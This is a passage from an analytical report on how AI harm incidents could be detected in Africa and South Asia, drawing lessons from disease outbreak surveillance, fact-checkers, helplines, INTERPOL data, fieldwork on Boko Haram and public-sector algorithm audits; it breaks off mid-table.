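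Scales and colleagues also tested whether big stories crowd out small ones. A 50 per cent rise in influenza reports was associated with a 4 per cent fall in reports of other diseases in the same feed, but they found no such effect for cholera, bird flu or food poisoning. Competition for space therefore seems a minor problem compared with which newsrooms a scanner covers.

A news-scanning system can miss an entire epidemic if it doesn't cover the local language. *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* describes an alert system that could not process Portuguese and missed a 2008 dengue epidemic in the Brazilian state of Ceará. The system also did not detect the early stages of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Mexico until 21 April. By 2016, GPHIN covered nine languages and HealthMap fifteen, both probably more than AIM covers now.

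The same geographic skew appears outside infectious disease. *Event-Based Surveillance of Poisonings and Potentially Hazardous Exposures* covers twelve months of media reports during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States and Canada accounted for 38 per cent of the reports and sub-Saharan Africa for 9.4 per cent. All 26 reports from Oceania concerned Australia or New Zealand. Poisonings are arguably a better comparison for AI incidents than epidemics are, because many poisonings involve a product that harms people one at a time.

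Slow harms also get less attention than sudden ones. According to *An Evaluation of Global Hazard Communication with Ethical Considerations*, droughts made up around 6 per cent of the world's confirmed hazards from 2005 to 2015, but 0.4 per cent of those in one widely used disaster database and 2.8 per cent in another. A credit model that refuses slightly too many people for years also does harm slowly, so it may be overlooked in the same way.

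A real difference in risk could explain some of these patterns. *Characteristics of the 100 largest modern zoonotic disease outbreaks* argues that this is unlikely for diseases that pass from animals to people, because poorer countries at lower latitudes are just as populous and often have a greater variety of diseases. Nobody has a similar independent reason to think that AI harm is as common in Niger as in Canada, so a skewed count of AI incidents is harder to interpret than a skewed count of outbreaks.

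The WHO's list from the late 1990s drew mainly on informal sources, yet 43 per cent of its outbreaks were in the African region and only 2 per cent in industrialised countries. This apparent counterexample is mostly a result of selection. The team looked for outbreaks that might cross borders or require outside help, and it assumed that industrialised countries could deal with their own. Grein and colleagues acknowledge that this over-represents developing countries. They add that half of the listed outbreaks were in countries in crisis, where media attention may have led to some over-reporting.

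So editors with a clear purpose can compile a list that concentrates on poor countries, even from a feed that does not. AI incident databases could do this fairly cheaply, for instance by sending every possible African incident to a human editor. But editors can only choose among the reports that reach them. If no source in the feed carried a story, the most they could do is add one that did.

### What local newspapers add

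Schwind, Wolking and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of Local Media Surveillance for Improved Disease Recognition and Monitoring*, tested the effect of adding local print media to HealthMap's sources. Project staff in five countries listed the newspapers and magazines on sale near them, chose a few that did not already feed into HealthMap or Google News, and read them weekly for 16 weeks in 2012 and 2013. They summarised relevant articles in English, and a moderator passed the summaries to HealthMap.

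| Country | Papers in the weekly scan | Events in those papers | Of these, not in HealthMap | Events only in HealthMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 5 | 28 | 21 | 20 |
| Bolivia | 2 | 24 | 15 | 97 |
| Cameroon | 5 | 29 | 29 | 7 |
| Tanzania | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Uganda | 3 | 0 | 0 | 106 |

The people reading local papers found 87 events, and HealthMap missed 71 of them. In Cameroon and Tanzania, the two methods found no events in common. This is the best evidence that a global feed can miss most of what local papers report.

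The figure of 71 somewhat overstates how well the method worked. More than half of the 87 were "risk events", meaning conditions that might help a disease spread, and HealthMap was not built to find those. In Cameroon, 11 of the 29 articles were about wildlife poaching or trafficking. Nobody checked whether the articles were accurate.

Ebola, Marburg virus and measles all broke out in Uganda during the study, but the readers there found nothing. They had to skip any paper with an online edition, which ruled out many of the national newspapers, and the three that remained carried no relevant stories. Schwind and colleagues concluded that the method depends heavily on choosing the right sources.

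Scanning newspapers was cheap. In Tanzania the papers cost $62.33 for 16 weeks, or about $10 per event, plus roughly an hour of a reader's time each week. It was also slow, and reports took more than a week on average to appear on HealthMap. Coordinators had trouble finding readers who knew the local language and could write summaries in English.

A similar arrangement in Kano might be one person who reads three or four Hausa papers a week and sends possible AI incidents to the AIID. It would probably cost about as little. The reader would almost certainly find fewer cases than someone scanning for disease, and might go months without finding any, because newspapers write about cholera far more often than about a lender's software.

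National scanning also has gaps. A contractor in Bangladesh compiles a daily digest of health stories in Bengali and English for the government, and it has turned up outbreaks that officials might not otherwise have investigated. But the contractor reads only newspapers available in the capital, and *Low-Cost National Media-Based Surveillance System for Public Health Events, Bangladesh* does not measure how well those newspapers cover remote areas. The readers in the five-country study counted 455 print titles in their part of Bangladesh alone.

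Several of those readers said that people got most of their health news from radio and television, which the project had excluded because transcripts were hard to obtain. Software has since made transcripts easier to get. Fitzner describes a tool that turns online and local FM radio into text and passes it to EIOS. The tool could in principle also pick up reports of AI incidents, if it works in the languages the stations use.

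### Reports from villages, schools and clinics

Vietnam ran one of the best-documented programmes that did not depend on the media. *Event-Based Surveillance at Community and Healthcare Facilities, Vietnam, 2016–2017* (Clara, Do and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot in four of the country's 63 provinces, which together had about 6.3 million inhabitants. The organisers trained some 8,000 people, most of them village health workers and their helpers. They also recruited people well placed to notice trouble, including money lenders, insurance agents, landlords and factory managers.

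In one case where community reporting worked well, two guests fell ill with diarrhoea and vomiting after a wedding meal in September 2016. A village health worker heard about it and phoned the commune health station within 30 minutes. Staff from the station and the district visited the village and found 93 more people ill, 38 of whom needed hospital treatment. The response began within three hours.

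Teachers' reports of unusual absences led to the detection of several outbreaks of mumps and chickenpox. Village workers also noticed links between patients that doctors missed, because the workers knew which patients were neighbours or colleagues. Noticing such links is probably the main advantage of community reporting for AI harm as well. A doctor sees one patient and a bank clerk sees one refused customer, but a market trader may know five people who lost money to the same fake voice message.

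From September 2016 to May 2017, commune stations passed 2,520 signals to the districts, which verified 176 of them (7 per cent). That is about one verified event for every 45 people trained. Other programmes had very different rates.

| Programme | Who or what raised the signals | Reports counted | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, four provinces | Village health workers, teachers and others | 2,520 that reached districts | 7% |
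| Cameroon, Yaoundé | Staff of health facilities | 30 | 50% |
| Ethiopia | Staff of health centres | Not given | 64% |
| Nigeria, before screening | Web search tool and call centre | 43,631 | 0.14% |
| Nigeria, after screening | The same | 138 | 46% |
| Sierra Leone | Village volunteers | 12,126 | 2% |

The Nigerian figures come from Beebeejaun, Elston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of National Event-Based Surveillance, Nigeria, 2016–2018*. The proportion of signals that were events depends heavily on which signals are counted, since the same 63 events are 46 per cent of the signals that staff escalated and about one in 700 of the raw ones. *Strengthening timely detection and reporting of unusual respiratory events from health facilities* gives the figures for Cameroon and Ethiopia, and suggests that clinicians do some filtering themselves before they report anything. The Sierra Leone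 figure counts suspected as well as confirmed cases.

A low rate may therefore only mean that a programme counts rumours that clinicians elsewhere would have dismissed without reporting, so it is not in itself a sign of failure. Somebody still has to spend time on each of those rumours, however.

Vietnam's programme was fast by its own measure, averaging under 24 hours from detection to notification and under 48 hours from detection to response. For suspected bird flu, the averages were 3.4 and 4.5 hours. Clara and colleagues write that staff detected and reported all events within 48 hours, but their timings include a notification of hand, foot and mouth disease that took 171 hours. Only 24 of the 43 districts returned the form with the timings, and the better-organised districts may have been more likely to return it.

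These hours cannot be compared with the weeks in the news-scanning studies, because the Vietnamese figures are counted from when somebody noticed a signal and the news-scanning figures from the first illness. Vietnam also had not kept usable records of earlier outbreaks, so the evidence that the pilot led to earlier detection is mainly the opinion of the people who ran it, more than 80 per cent of whom agreed that it did.

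### Costs and staying power

The Vietnamese pilot's supplies included 47 computers with printers, 15,000 posters for public places, 1,300 logbooks and 700,000 leaflets, but the published account does not give their cost. Outside funders paid for the training, each province received a start-up grant, and the officials in charge of districts and provinces got a small monthly payment. The Cameroonian pilot also needed money for training, posters, phones and phone credit.

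Keeping people reporting is harder. In Yaoundé, clinics reported regularly for the first five weeks and then less often, until a refresher course brought reporting back up. Volunteers in Sierra Leone kept up better, with 82 per cent reporting to a supervisor at least once a week. But according to *Community Event-Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease in Sierra Leone*, a consortium of 15 charities planned to have the scheme fully running by March 2015 and managed it only in June, after the epidemic had peaked. Organisers who wait until a crisis to recruit volunteers will probably be too late.

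There is little evidence on what happens after a grant ends, because most of the evaluations took place while outside money was still coming in. Vietnam took the most promising step in March 2018, when its health ministry ordered all provinces to adopt event-based surveillance, which allowed them to request money for it from their own budgets. Schwind and colleagues say it is an open question whether newspaper scanning can survive without large donors. Nobody had even properly documented which countries in the WHO African region had event-based surveillance, so Ogundiran, Williams and colleagues (2026) surveyed all 47 member states just before the pandemic for *Event-based surveillance in the WHO African region*.

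An AI programme would face the same problem, with fewer events to keep people interested. A volunteer could wait two years for an AI incident and forget the training by then, whereas a health worker who sees an outbreak or two a year has a reason to stay alert. Adding a few AI signals to an existing scheme for health, consumer complaints or legal aid therefore looks more realistic than building a separate network, though nobody seems to have tried either.

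### How a signal definition sets the workload

Volunteers cannot diagnose cholera, so programmes give them a description of what to look for. One pilot asked for reports of "anyone who has three abundant liquid stools during the day", which fitted almost every case of diarrhoea. According to *The practice of event-based surveillance*, this produced 1,500 signals in one district in a year, and investigators found no cholera.

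A narrower definition counts only acute watery diarrhoea with severe dehydration or death in people aged five or over. It excludes mild cases and children under five, who often have diarrhoea for other reasons, so it misses some true cases. This is usually tolerable for cholera, because a spreading outbreak will eventually make an adult severely ill, and the narrower definition delays detection by some days.

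This reasoning works less well for AI. A discriminatory credit model may never produce a severe case that stands out, so a definition that excludes mild harm could leave it permanently undetected.

Definitions can also change in use. The Vietnamese pilot defined some signals as clusters of cases, but leaders in some areas decided on their own to accept single cases, partly because another regulation required reports of every case of certain diseases. Clara and colleagues attribute the low share of verified signals to the acceptance of single cases. Volunteers also found words such as "severe", "dehydration" and "complications" too technical. The organisers shortened and simplified the list of signals after nine months, and planned to test it again before expanding the pilot.

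### Three draft signals for AI harm

The Vietnamese list describes things that an untrained person can see, such as a dog that has bitten several people, many children absent with the same illness, or many people buying the same kind of medicine at the pharmacy. Someone else determines the cause. Signals for AI harm should likewise not require the reporter to know that AI played a part. The following three signals are untested illustrations.

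- Someone lost money after a call, voice message or video from a person they know, and that person says they never made it.
- A camera, fingerprint reader or phone app took someone for another person or failed to recognise them, and they were arrested or lost food, pay or medical care.
- Within one month, three or more people in the same village, market or workplace who had always repaid on time were refused a loan without a reason.

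The first would also pick up human impersonators, and the second would also pick up broken scanners. Both describe a serious loss to one identifiable person, so the number of reports should stay manageable and an investigator could interview that person.

The loan signal is more delicate, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a programme covers 100 villages and a biased model affects five of them. In every village, 20 people with good repayment records apply for a loan each month. An unbiased lender refuses 5 per cent of them, and the biased model refuses 25 per cent. Refusals are independent, and the volunteer hears about all of them.

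For comparison, the first row of the table uses a cruder signal, which is three refusals among any 20 applicants. Lenders ordinarily refuse 30 per cent of the general public.

| Signal | Affected villages that report (of 5) | Other villages that report (of 95) | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three refusals of anyone | 5 | 92 | 5% |
| Three refusals of good payers | 4.5 | 7 | 39% |
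| Four refusals of good payers | 3.9 | 1.5 | 72% |

The crude signal has the same problem as the diarrhoea definition, because nearly every village reports every month. Restricting it to good payers removes more than nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses half an affected village on average. Raising the threshold from three to four removes most of the remaining false alarms, but the programme then misses more than a fifth of the affected villages each month.

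The result generously assumes that volunteers hear about every refusal and that the model's bias is large. If volunteers hear about only half of the refusals, the chance that an affected village reports under the three-refusal signal falls from 91 to 46 per cent, and even half may be optimistic because people are often ashamed of being refused credit. If the biased model refuses 8 per cent of good payers instead of 25, only about one affected village in five reports in a given month, compared with one in thirteen unaffected villages. A community signal could plausibly catch gross discrimination, but it would be nearly useless against a slight bias.

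### What a pilot would have to measure

Vietnam's health ministry developed monitoring tools alongside its programme, and *Developing monitoring and evaluation tools for event-based surveillance* separates measures of process from measures of outcome. An AI pilot would need both. To measure process, it should log every signal with its source, the definition it matched and the hours staff spent on it. Logs that start only after triage would omit most of the work, as the Nigerian figures show.

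Reports of AI incidents need more outcome categories than reports of disease. A report may turn out to be false, true without AI involvement, true with AI involvement, or impossible to settle. The last group could easily be the largest. A pilot that counted only confirmed AI incidents would not distinguish a village with no harm from one where investigators could not get the lender's records.

The pilot should record two delays, one from the harm to the first report and one from the report to a decision. The Vietnamese study measured only what happened after detection, and the time before detection is likely to be much longer for slow harms.

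The pilot would also need a baseline, which Vietnam lacked. The organisers could search AIM and the AIID for incidents in the same area over the preceding year and again during the pilot, much as Schwind and colleagues compared newspapers with HealthMap. A similar district without volunteers would help show whether a rise in reports came from the programme or from a wave of fraud. A year after the funding ends, somebody should count how many people still report.

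### Outbreaks that no system found

Nearly all of these studies start from outbreaks that someone detected. Kluberg and colleagues took theirs from the WHO's bulletin, so their median delay leaves out any outbreak that ended unnoticed in a remote district. If the missed outbreaks are mostly ones that would have taken a long time to find, the true delay in Africa is longer than 27 days. Better surveillance could even increase the measured delay for a while, by finding outbreaks late that would previously have been missed.

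In discussing the WHO's early list, Grein and colleagues acknowledged that the number of important outbreaks recognised only locally was unknown, though thought to be small. They gave no evidence that it was small.

Seasonal influenza can be used to check news-based surveillance because it returns regularly and laboratories count cases separately. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) used it to test how well these systems detected epidemics in 24 countries. Ganser's thesis on the same question compared HealthMap and EIOS against weekly laboratory counts. HealthMap did consistently better, but neither system detected the epidemics promptly, and both did better where they had more data. Ganser and colleagues concluded that poor data and infrequent reports made the systems slower and less sensitive in low- and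 middle-income countries.

This is a hard test for a news scanner because the start of an ordinary flu season gets little news coverage. The laboratory counts are also less reliable in countries with few laboratories. Still, this is the only evaluation here that compares scanners with data that don't depend on what they or their users found, and the scanners did noticeably worse in it than in the others.

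AI harm doesn't follow a regular season as flu does, and no laboratory counts cases of it every week. The closest substitute would be a separate record of the same harm in the same place, such as a bank's fraud complaints. Without one, an evaluation of a programme for detecting AI incidents would have the same limitation as the outbreak studies, because it couldn't show which incidents the programme missed.

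## Local sources that record AI harms

A bank's fraud complaints are one of several local records that could reveal AI incidents the global databases miss. In Africa, South Asia and Latin America, fact-checkers publish the fake videos they debunk, police forces log scams, and women's organisations interview survivors of online abuse. Hardly any of these groups set out to count AI incidents, so their figures need careful reading. They are also much better at finding deception than unfair decisions. The lender in Kano would probably appear in almost none of their records, because its refused applicants have no video to forward and no crime to report.

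### Fact-checkers and tiplines

The Indian fact-checking newsroom BOOM publishes unusually detailed counts of its work. It ran 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, and 219 of them (20.5 per cent) dealt with AI-generated content, according to Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*. There were 97 AI cases in 2023 and 108 in 2024. The 2024 cases made up 8.35 per cent of that year's fact-checks, which implies a total of about 1,290. From 2024 to 2025, then, AI cases doubled while total output fell by about a sixth. More fakes may have been circulating, or editors may have chosen AI stories more often because readers wanted them.

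BOOM logged 219 AI cases in one year, about ten times the 21 incidents that the AIAAIC Repository held for India in May 2024. The comparison overstates the gap because BOOM's cases are fact-checks, not incidents. BOOM classed 78 of them as "AI slop", low-quality synthetic material that people post to attract clicks. Examples include Lionel Messi at the Maha Kumbh, a Hindu festival, and a drunk man petting a tiger. Most of this material probably harmed nobody, though it included four fake animal attacks, which BOOM describes as designed to evoke fear.

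Another 45 cases were deepfakes of prominent Indians, including 22 of military leaders. Many appeared after India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025, and some showed commanders making false admissions about the conflict. These deepfakes look much more like AI incidents. If the 96 cases in neither group all caused harm and none of the slop did, BOOM's 2025 record would contain 141 incidents. But Chowdhury describes the 45 deepfakes as a coordinated campaign, so a database that groups related reports could reasonably record them as a single incident.

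A second Indian newsroom, Alt News, checked 39 AI-generated videos or images in 2025. Both newsrooms cover the same country, so the difference between 39 and the first newsroom's 219 must reflect staffing, definitions and choice of stories rather than how much AI content Indians saw. A region with one small fact-checker could therefore appear to have a fifth as many fakes as a region with one large one, even if the true numbers were equal. Where two newsrooms check the same fakes, the overlap between their lists can help estimate how many both missed.

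Fact-checkers find many cases by watching public posts, so they see little of what circulates in private groups. Tiplines fill part of this gap. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit runs one on WhatsApp, where anyone can forward an audio or video clip they suspect is AI-generated. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian industry body, set the unit up in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the national election, according to a World Economic Forum (2024) article published that August. By then the unit had reviewed hundreds of different files, mostly videos, as ThePrint also reported, but not all of them turned out to involve AI.

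The tipline doesn't accept images, so it can't help a woman whose classmates are sharing a fabricated nude photograph of her. It also depends on somebody doubting the clip. A father who believes a fake voice on the phone is his daughter's has no reason to forward anything. Even if he later learns the truth, he has no file to send unless he recorded the call.

Individual fact-checks can be good source material for an incident database. In January 2026 the Indian organisation CyberPeace examined a video in which the deputy chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir appeared to call India's prime minister an agent of Pakistan's intelligence service. The footage came from a real media appearance, but someone had added a false audio track, and a detection tool rated the voice as partly AI-generated. CyberPeace's *Digitally Manipulated Video Misrepresents Surinder Choudhary's Remarks on PM Modi* (2026)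 gives the target, the method and the finding. Its conclusion doesn't cover the video's effects, so an incident editor would still need to find out whether it harmed anyone.

African fact-checkers such as Africa Check do similar work, and the AIID's editors already scan some of them. This is probably partly why information harms dominate the global databases, since fact-checkers look for false information.

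*Key Findings* summarises a database from a small independent project that tries to cover all kinds of AI harm in India. It contains 282 incidents from 2021 to 2026, including voice-cloning fraud, blackmail with explicit deepfakes, and "digital arrests", in which fraudsters pose as police officers on video calls. Delhi and neighbouring Haryana lead with 25 incidents, while Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, has 15. Assam and Andhra Pradesh gained their first verified entries only after the compilers searched parliamentary sources, which suggests that the state counts partly reflect where the compilers had looked.

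The compilers call their numbers a minimum and suggest that the real scale could be ten times larger. They don't calculate this figure, so it is best read as a guess. But they give sensible reasons to expect a large undercount. Victims of sexual blackmail feel ashamed, elderly victims of fraud doubt that the system will help them, and rural victims often have nowhere nearby to report.

### Online abuse that stays private

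Helpline staff can hear about abuse that never becomes public. The Digital Rights Foundation has run a helpline in Pakistan since 2016, and callers can get legal advice and help with securing their accounts. A caller might report a fabricated picture that only she and the blackmailer have seen, which a fact-checker could not find. But she may not know how the blackmailer made the picture, and unless the intake form asks about it, staff will probably log an AI case as ordinary blackmail. A helpline also misses anyone who can't safely call, which is a serious limitation when the abuser lives in the same house.

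*Digital Violence Against Women in Africa* is the most wide-ranging account of this kind of abuse on the continent. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union body that monitors the continent's human rights charter, published the draft study for consultation on 3 November 2026. The University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights and the campaign group Equality Now produced the draft, according to AIthropology Lab's *The violence left out of the record* (2026). The draft combines five regional reports on twenty countries, covering 2019 to June 2026. The regional teams studied laws and court rulings and interviewed organisations, officials and internet providers. Some also surveyed survivors or held focus groups.

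None of the twenty countries has a comprehensive law on digital violence against women or a dedicated legal response to abuse with AI-generated content. Only Mauritius has a dedicated monitoring system. In East Africa, none of the four countries studied includes digital abuse in a national database of gender-based violence, and police statistics in Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania don't separate female from male victims of cybercrime.

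The available figures are hard to combine. Estimates of how many women have experienced digital violence range from 11 to 89 per cent in North Africa alone, which the draft attributes to incompatible methods. The draft warns against pooling such figures into a continental estimate, but its conclusions state that about one in three of the women surveyed or interviewed had experienced digital violence. It doesn't explain how it derived this figure from studies with different samples and questions. The figure is therefore not a usable estimate for Africa, and it isn't specific to AI.

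Some women also take a legal risk when they report abuse. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, authorities can apply obscenity or public decency laws to the woman in an intimate image, even one fabricated with AI, as well as to the person who shared it without her consent. A low number of police reports in these countries is therefore very weak evidence that the abuse is rare. If one of these countries repealed such a law and reports then rose, the increase would most likely mean that reporting had become safer.

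Household surveys avoid part of this problem because interviewers ask everyone in the sample, including women who would never approach the police. In early November 2026 the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics presented a national health survey with its first questions on violence through technology. AIthropology Lab reports that 26 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 had experienced it, and that husbands and partners were among the most frequent perpetrators. Some women presumably did not tell the interviewer either, especially if their husband was at home.

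The Kenyan figure covers abuse through any technology, so AI cases could be a tiny part of it. A future survey could ask whether anyone had shared a fake picture or recording of the respondent. The answers wouldn't establish that AI was involved, but they would give a count of suspected cases without relying on victims to come forward.

### Where INTERPOL's 55 per cent comes from

On 3 August 2026 INTERPOL announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The figure comes from a survey of officials, not a count of police records.

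For its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries and received responses from 36. Respondents worked for police forces, national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities. INTERPOL asked them how often AI was used in the cybercrime cases they had observed, and they could answer "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" or "not sure". INTERPOL then wrote that 55 per cent of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently".

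These percentages almost certainly describe countries rather than cases, because "occasionally" can describe how often a police force encounters AI, but not whether a single case involves it. The figures of 47 and 8 per cent match 17 and 3 countries out of 36. Those 20 countries are 55.6 per cent of the total, which INTERPOL would have published as 56 rather than 55 if it had not added the two rounded figures. INTERPOL doesn't state how many countries gave each answer, so this is an inference.

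The share of cases involving AI could be far lower than 55 per cent. Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that AI features in half of all cases in the three "frequently" countries, 5 per cent in the 17 "occasionally" countries and 1 per cent in the rest. The average across the 36 countries would be 7 per cent, but the survey would give the same result.

The respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved, but only 22 per cent of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and 94 per cent of agencies reported insufficient forensic tools. An officer without training could easily miss a cloned voice, or blame AI for a well-written scam that a person composed. INTERPOL compared the survey with data from security companies to reduce reporting bias. But those companies count things like malicious e-mails and infected computers, and these counts can't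 show what share of police cases involved AI.

The figure came from a survey question about how often officials notice AI, but later sources stated it more firmly. CADE's *Africa faces rising AI-enabled cybercrime as calls grow for rights-based local solutions* gives it as the share of reported cybercrime that is "AI-enabled". AIM recorded the news coverage as a single incident, OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa*. The machine-written summary of that incident also attributes $484 million in losses to criminals using AI, but in INTERPOL's report that sum is the reported loss from all cybercrime in Africa in 2025.

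Police data can still be useful. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. INTERPOL attributes the increase mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen passwords and automated deception, but it gives no separate figure for AI. It also cites an estimate of at least $5 billion in direct damage in 2025. If that estimate is roughly right, reported losses were about a tenth of the total.

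INTERPOL's individual cases are more informative than its totals. In Uganda, for example, a deepfake of a prominent public figure promoted a fraudulent investment scheme, and people lost more than $2 million before the authorities intervened. An incident database could record the place, method and harm in this case, but could not do the same for INTERPOL's 55 per cent figure.

A few countries have channels that could supply more cases of AI harm. Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius require disclosure of cyber incidents within 72 hours, and Ghana within 24. In February 2025 Burkina Faso launched Alerte-BCLCC, a platform where citizens can report cybercrime. Adding a question about suspected fake voices or videos would take very little effort, though the answers would need checking. These channels are for cybercrime, so they wouldn't collect complaints about a biased but legal algorithm.

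INTERPOL's closest parallel to the Kano lender is its description of predatory loan apps in West and Central Africa. Unlicensed companies offered small loans to collect personal data, then harassed borrowers with automated calls and threats of public exposure. Authorities in Côte d'Ivoire shut down two such services. The threats gave police a reason to act, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a licensed lender has no comparable complaint to bring to the police.

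Police surveys elsewhere have similar limits. INTERPOL's report on Asia and the South Pacific draws on 18 countries, more than half of which reported that cybercrime makes up over 30 per cent of national crime, according to Digital Watch's *INTERPOL report warns of rising cybercrime across Asia-Pacific*. These figures indicate how large officials think the problem is, but they don't count AI incidents.

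### What fieldwork revealed about Boko Haram

Victims of an attack can't tell whether the armed group used a chatbot to plan it. Until recently, researchers relied mostly on traces in online forums and Telegram groups, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). These traces suggested that jihadists used AI largely for propaganda and recruitment. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described the use of AI by terrorist groups in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication".

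Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, reached a very different conclusion by interviewing former members of such a group. Juelich's study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, was published on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. It is based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions in north-eastern Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the interviewees described specialist units that used commercial chatbots to advise commanders on weapons and attacks. Former members of one faction also recalled training sessions with foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025.

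Outside observers still considered the technology marginal about two years after organised training began. Most ordinary fighters weren't allowed to use the chatbots, so few people could have revealed the practice. Apart from the group and its trainers, probably only the AI companies could have seen the queries.

The interviews were possible because Juelich had worked on the subject for almost a decade. Even then, Juelich told France 24, people would open up only after a lot of trust-building. This makes the method very hard to scale, because a monitoring programme would need years to build similar personal contacts, whereas it could hire someone to read Hausa newspapers within a month.

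The evidence is limited because former members relied on memory and may have exaggerated their own importance or played down their part in violence. They had also left the group and agreed to talk, so they may not be typical. But Juelich interviewed each person about twice on average and so could return to unclear points. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what Klein's own work had begun to uncover.

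The study provides much stronger evidence that both factions used AI in an organised way than it does about the resulting harm. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and did not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. This also makes the findings hard to record in the AIID, because an editor could not easily connect what the interviewees described to a particular attack with a date and known victims.

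The findings were also dated by the time they appeared. The most recent interviews took place in mid-2025, about a year before publication. They cover AI use in 2023 and 2024, though one former fighter could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Chatbots and their safeguards may have changed a good deal since then. About three years passed between the first reported training and public knowledge of it, compared with a median of 43 days for the African outbreaks in the WHO's bulletin.

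### Welfare, identity and credit systems

The harms described so far all involve someone who lies, threatens or attacks. When a government uses a model to decide who gets food rations or whom the police should stop, there may be no culprit and no public content. The people affected often don't know that a model exists.

Digital-rights organisations pay the most attention to these systems, but they tend to publish analysis rather than case counts. In a 2026 primer on AI, the pan-African group Paradigm Initiative criticised surveillance without sufficient accountability and asked what redress people have when systems harm them. CADE also reports the group's warning that standards can exclude women, rural communities, people with disabilities and speakers of African languages if nobody considers them during development. Such analysis is useful for deciding where to look, but it doesn't show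 how many people a given system has harmed.

Some groups list AI systems whether or not they have caused harm. India's Internet Freedom Foundation, for example, tracks government facial recognition projects. These lists show where AI is in use, which helps measure exposure.

Field assessments gather evidence closer to where harm occurs. The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA) worked with Kenya's human rights commission and the Danish Institute for Human Rights to study digital health care in four Kenyan counties. They collected data while Kenya was replacing its national health insurance fund, and looked particularly at women and vulnerable groups. CIPESA's *Human Rights Implications of Health Care Digitalisation in Kenya* notes that public examples of such assessments are hard to find. The study covers digital services in general, so it could include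 harms that did not involve AI, such as a patient losing care because of a faulty database.

The most direct evidence comes from audits, in which outsiders examine a system's data, behaviour or effects. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted the audits available for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They looked for audits commissioned from an outside auditor (second-party) and audits that outsiders carried out independently (third-party). They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years, or roughly ten to fifteen under the strictest definition. They found no full published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

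Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector. Even if twenty audits had each covered a different one, more than 90% would have gone unexamined. Little public information exists about the algorithms' status, so some may no longer be in use. Nobody has made a similar list for the other regions, and the number of unexamined systems there is unknown.

An audit can uncover harm that all other local sources would miss. Police in Buenos Aires used a facial recognition system that the law restricted to a list of fugitives. Two civil-society organisations challenged the system in court, and the court ordered technical examinations, which showed that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. Most of those people presumably did not know about the searches, since they had received no fake video or threatening message to alert them.

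Auditors can also find patterns that are not visible in individual complaints. Eticas, an auditing organisation, examined a child-welfare model that used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. It concluded that the model in practice detected poverty, and that it frequently scored children who were not in its training data. A mother under investigation might well feel that officials had singled her out for being poor, but she could not show this from her own case.

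Eticas delivered that report in March 2020, but it was never released. Neither was its audit of an algorithm that matched job seekers with vacancies. Only one of the three second-party audits that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe in Latin America is public, and it covers a Brazilian system that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. Counting published audits therefore understates how many failures someone already knows about.

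Some investigators cannot get access to the system they want to examine. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, which the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records across databases. The authorities denied it access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead. An investigator in Kano would face the same obstacle.

Researchers without access to a system's software can sometimes detect unequal treatment from data on outcomes. LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment programme, which relied on the national identity system Aadhaar, and documented delays and rejected payments by caste. Such data doesn't establish that AI caused the unequal treatment, since an ordinary database error could also delay a labourer's wages.

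Galdon Clavell and Magaard's count deserves some caution. They recommend that funders require more audits, which would benefit their publisher, the Eticas Foundation, because it carries out audits. The total also depends on what counts as an audit. They exclude more than a dozen assessments of Chilean public-sector models because only case summaries are available, and they include three Indian audits of commercial face and speech recognition services rather than public systems. Counting differently might double the total, but it would hardly change the comparison with hundreds of deployed systems.

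Private credit is covered even less, since none of the listed audits examined a lender. Borrowers who are refused loans might complain on local radio. Around 2016, a United Nations innovation lab in Kampala, Uganda, developed speech recognition for Luganda, Acholi and Ugandan English to search talk shows for subjects such as disease outbreaks and refugees. Similar software could look for several callers complaining about the same lender. Nobody appears to have used it to detect AI harms, and callers would only be reporting refusals, so someone would still have to investigate whether an algorithm caused them.

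The table below rates how well each kind of source can detect each kind of harm. Nobody has measured detection rates for any of these sources, so the ratings are judgements based on how cases reach them.

| Source | Public fakes | Fraud | Private sexual abuse | Use by armed groups | Welfare, identity and credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | Good | Some | Poor | Propaganda only | Poor |
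| Messaging-app tiplines | Good | Some | Poor | Propaganda only | Poor |
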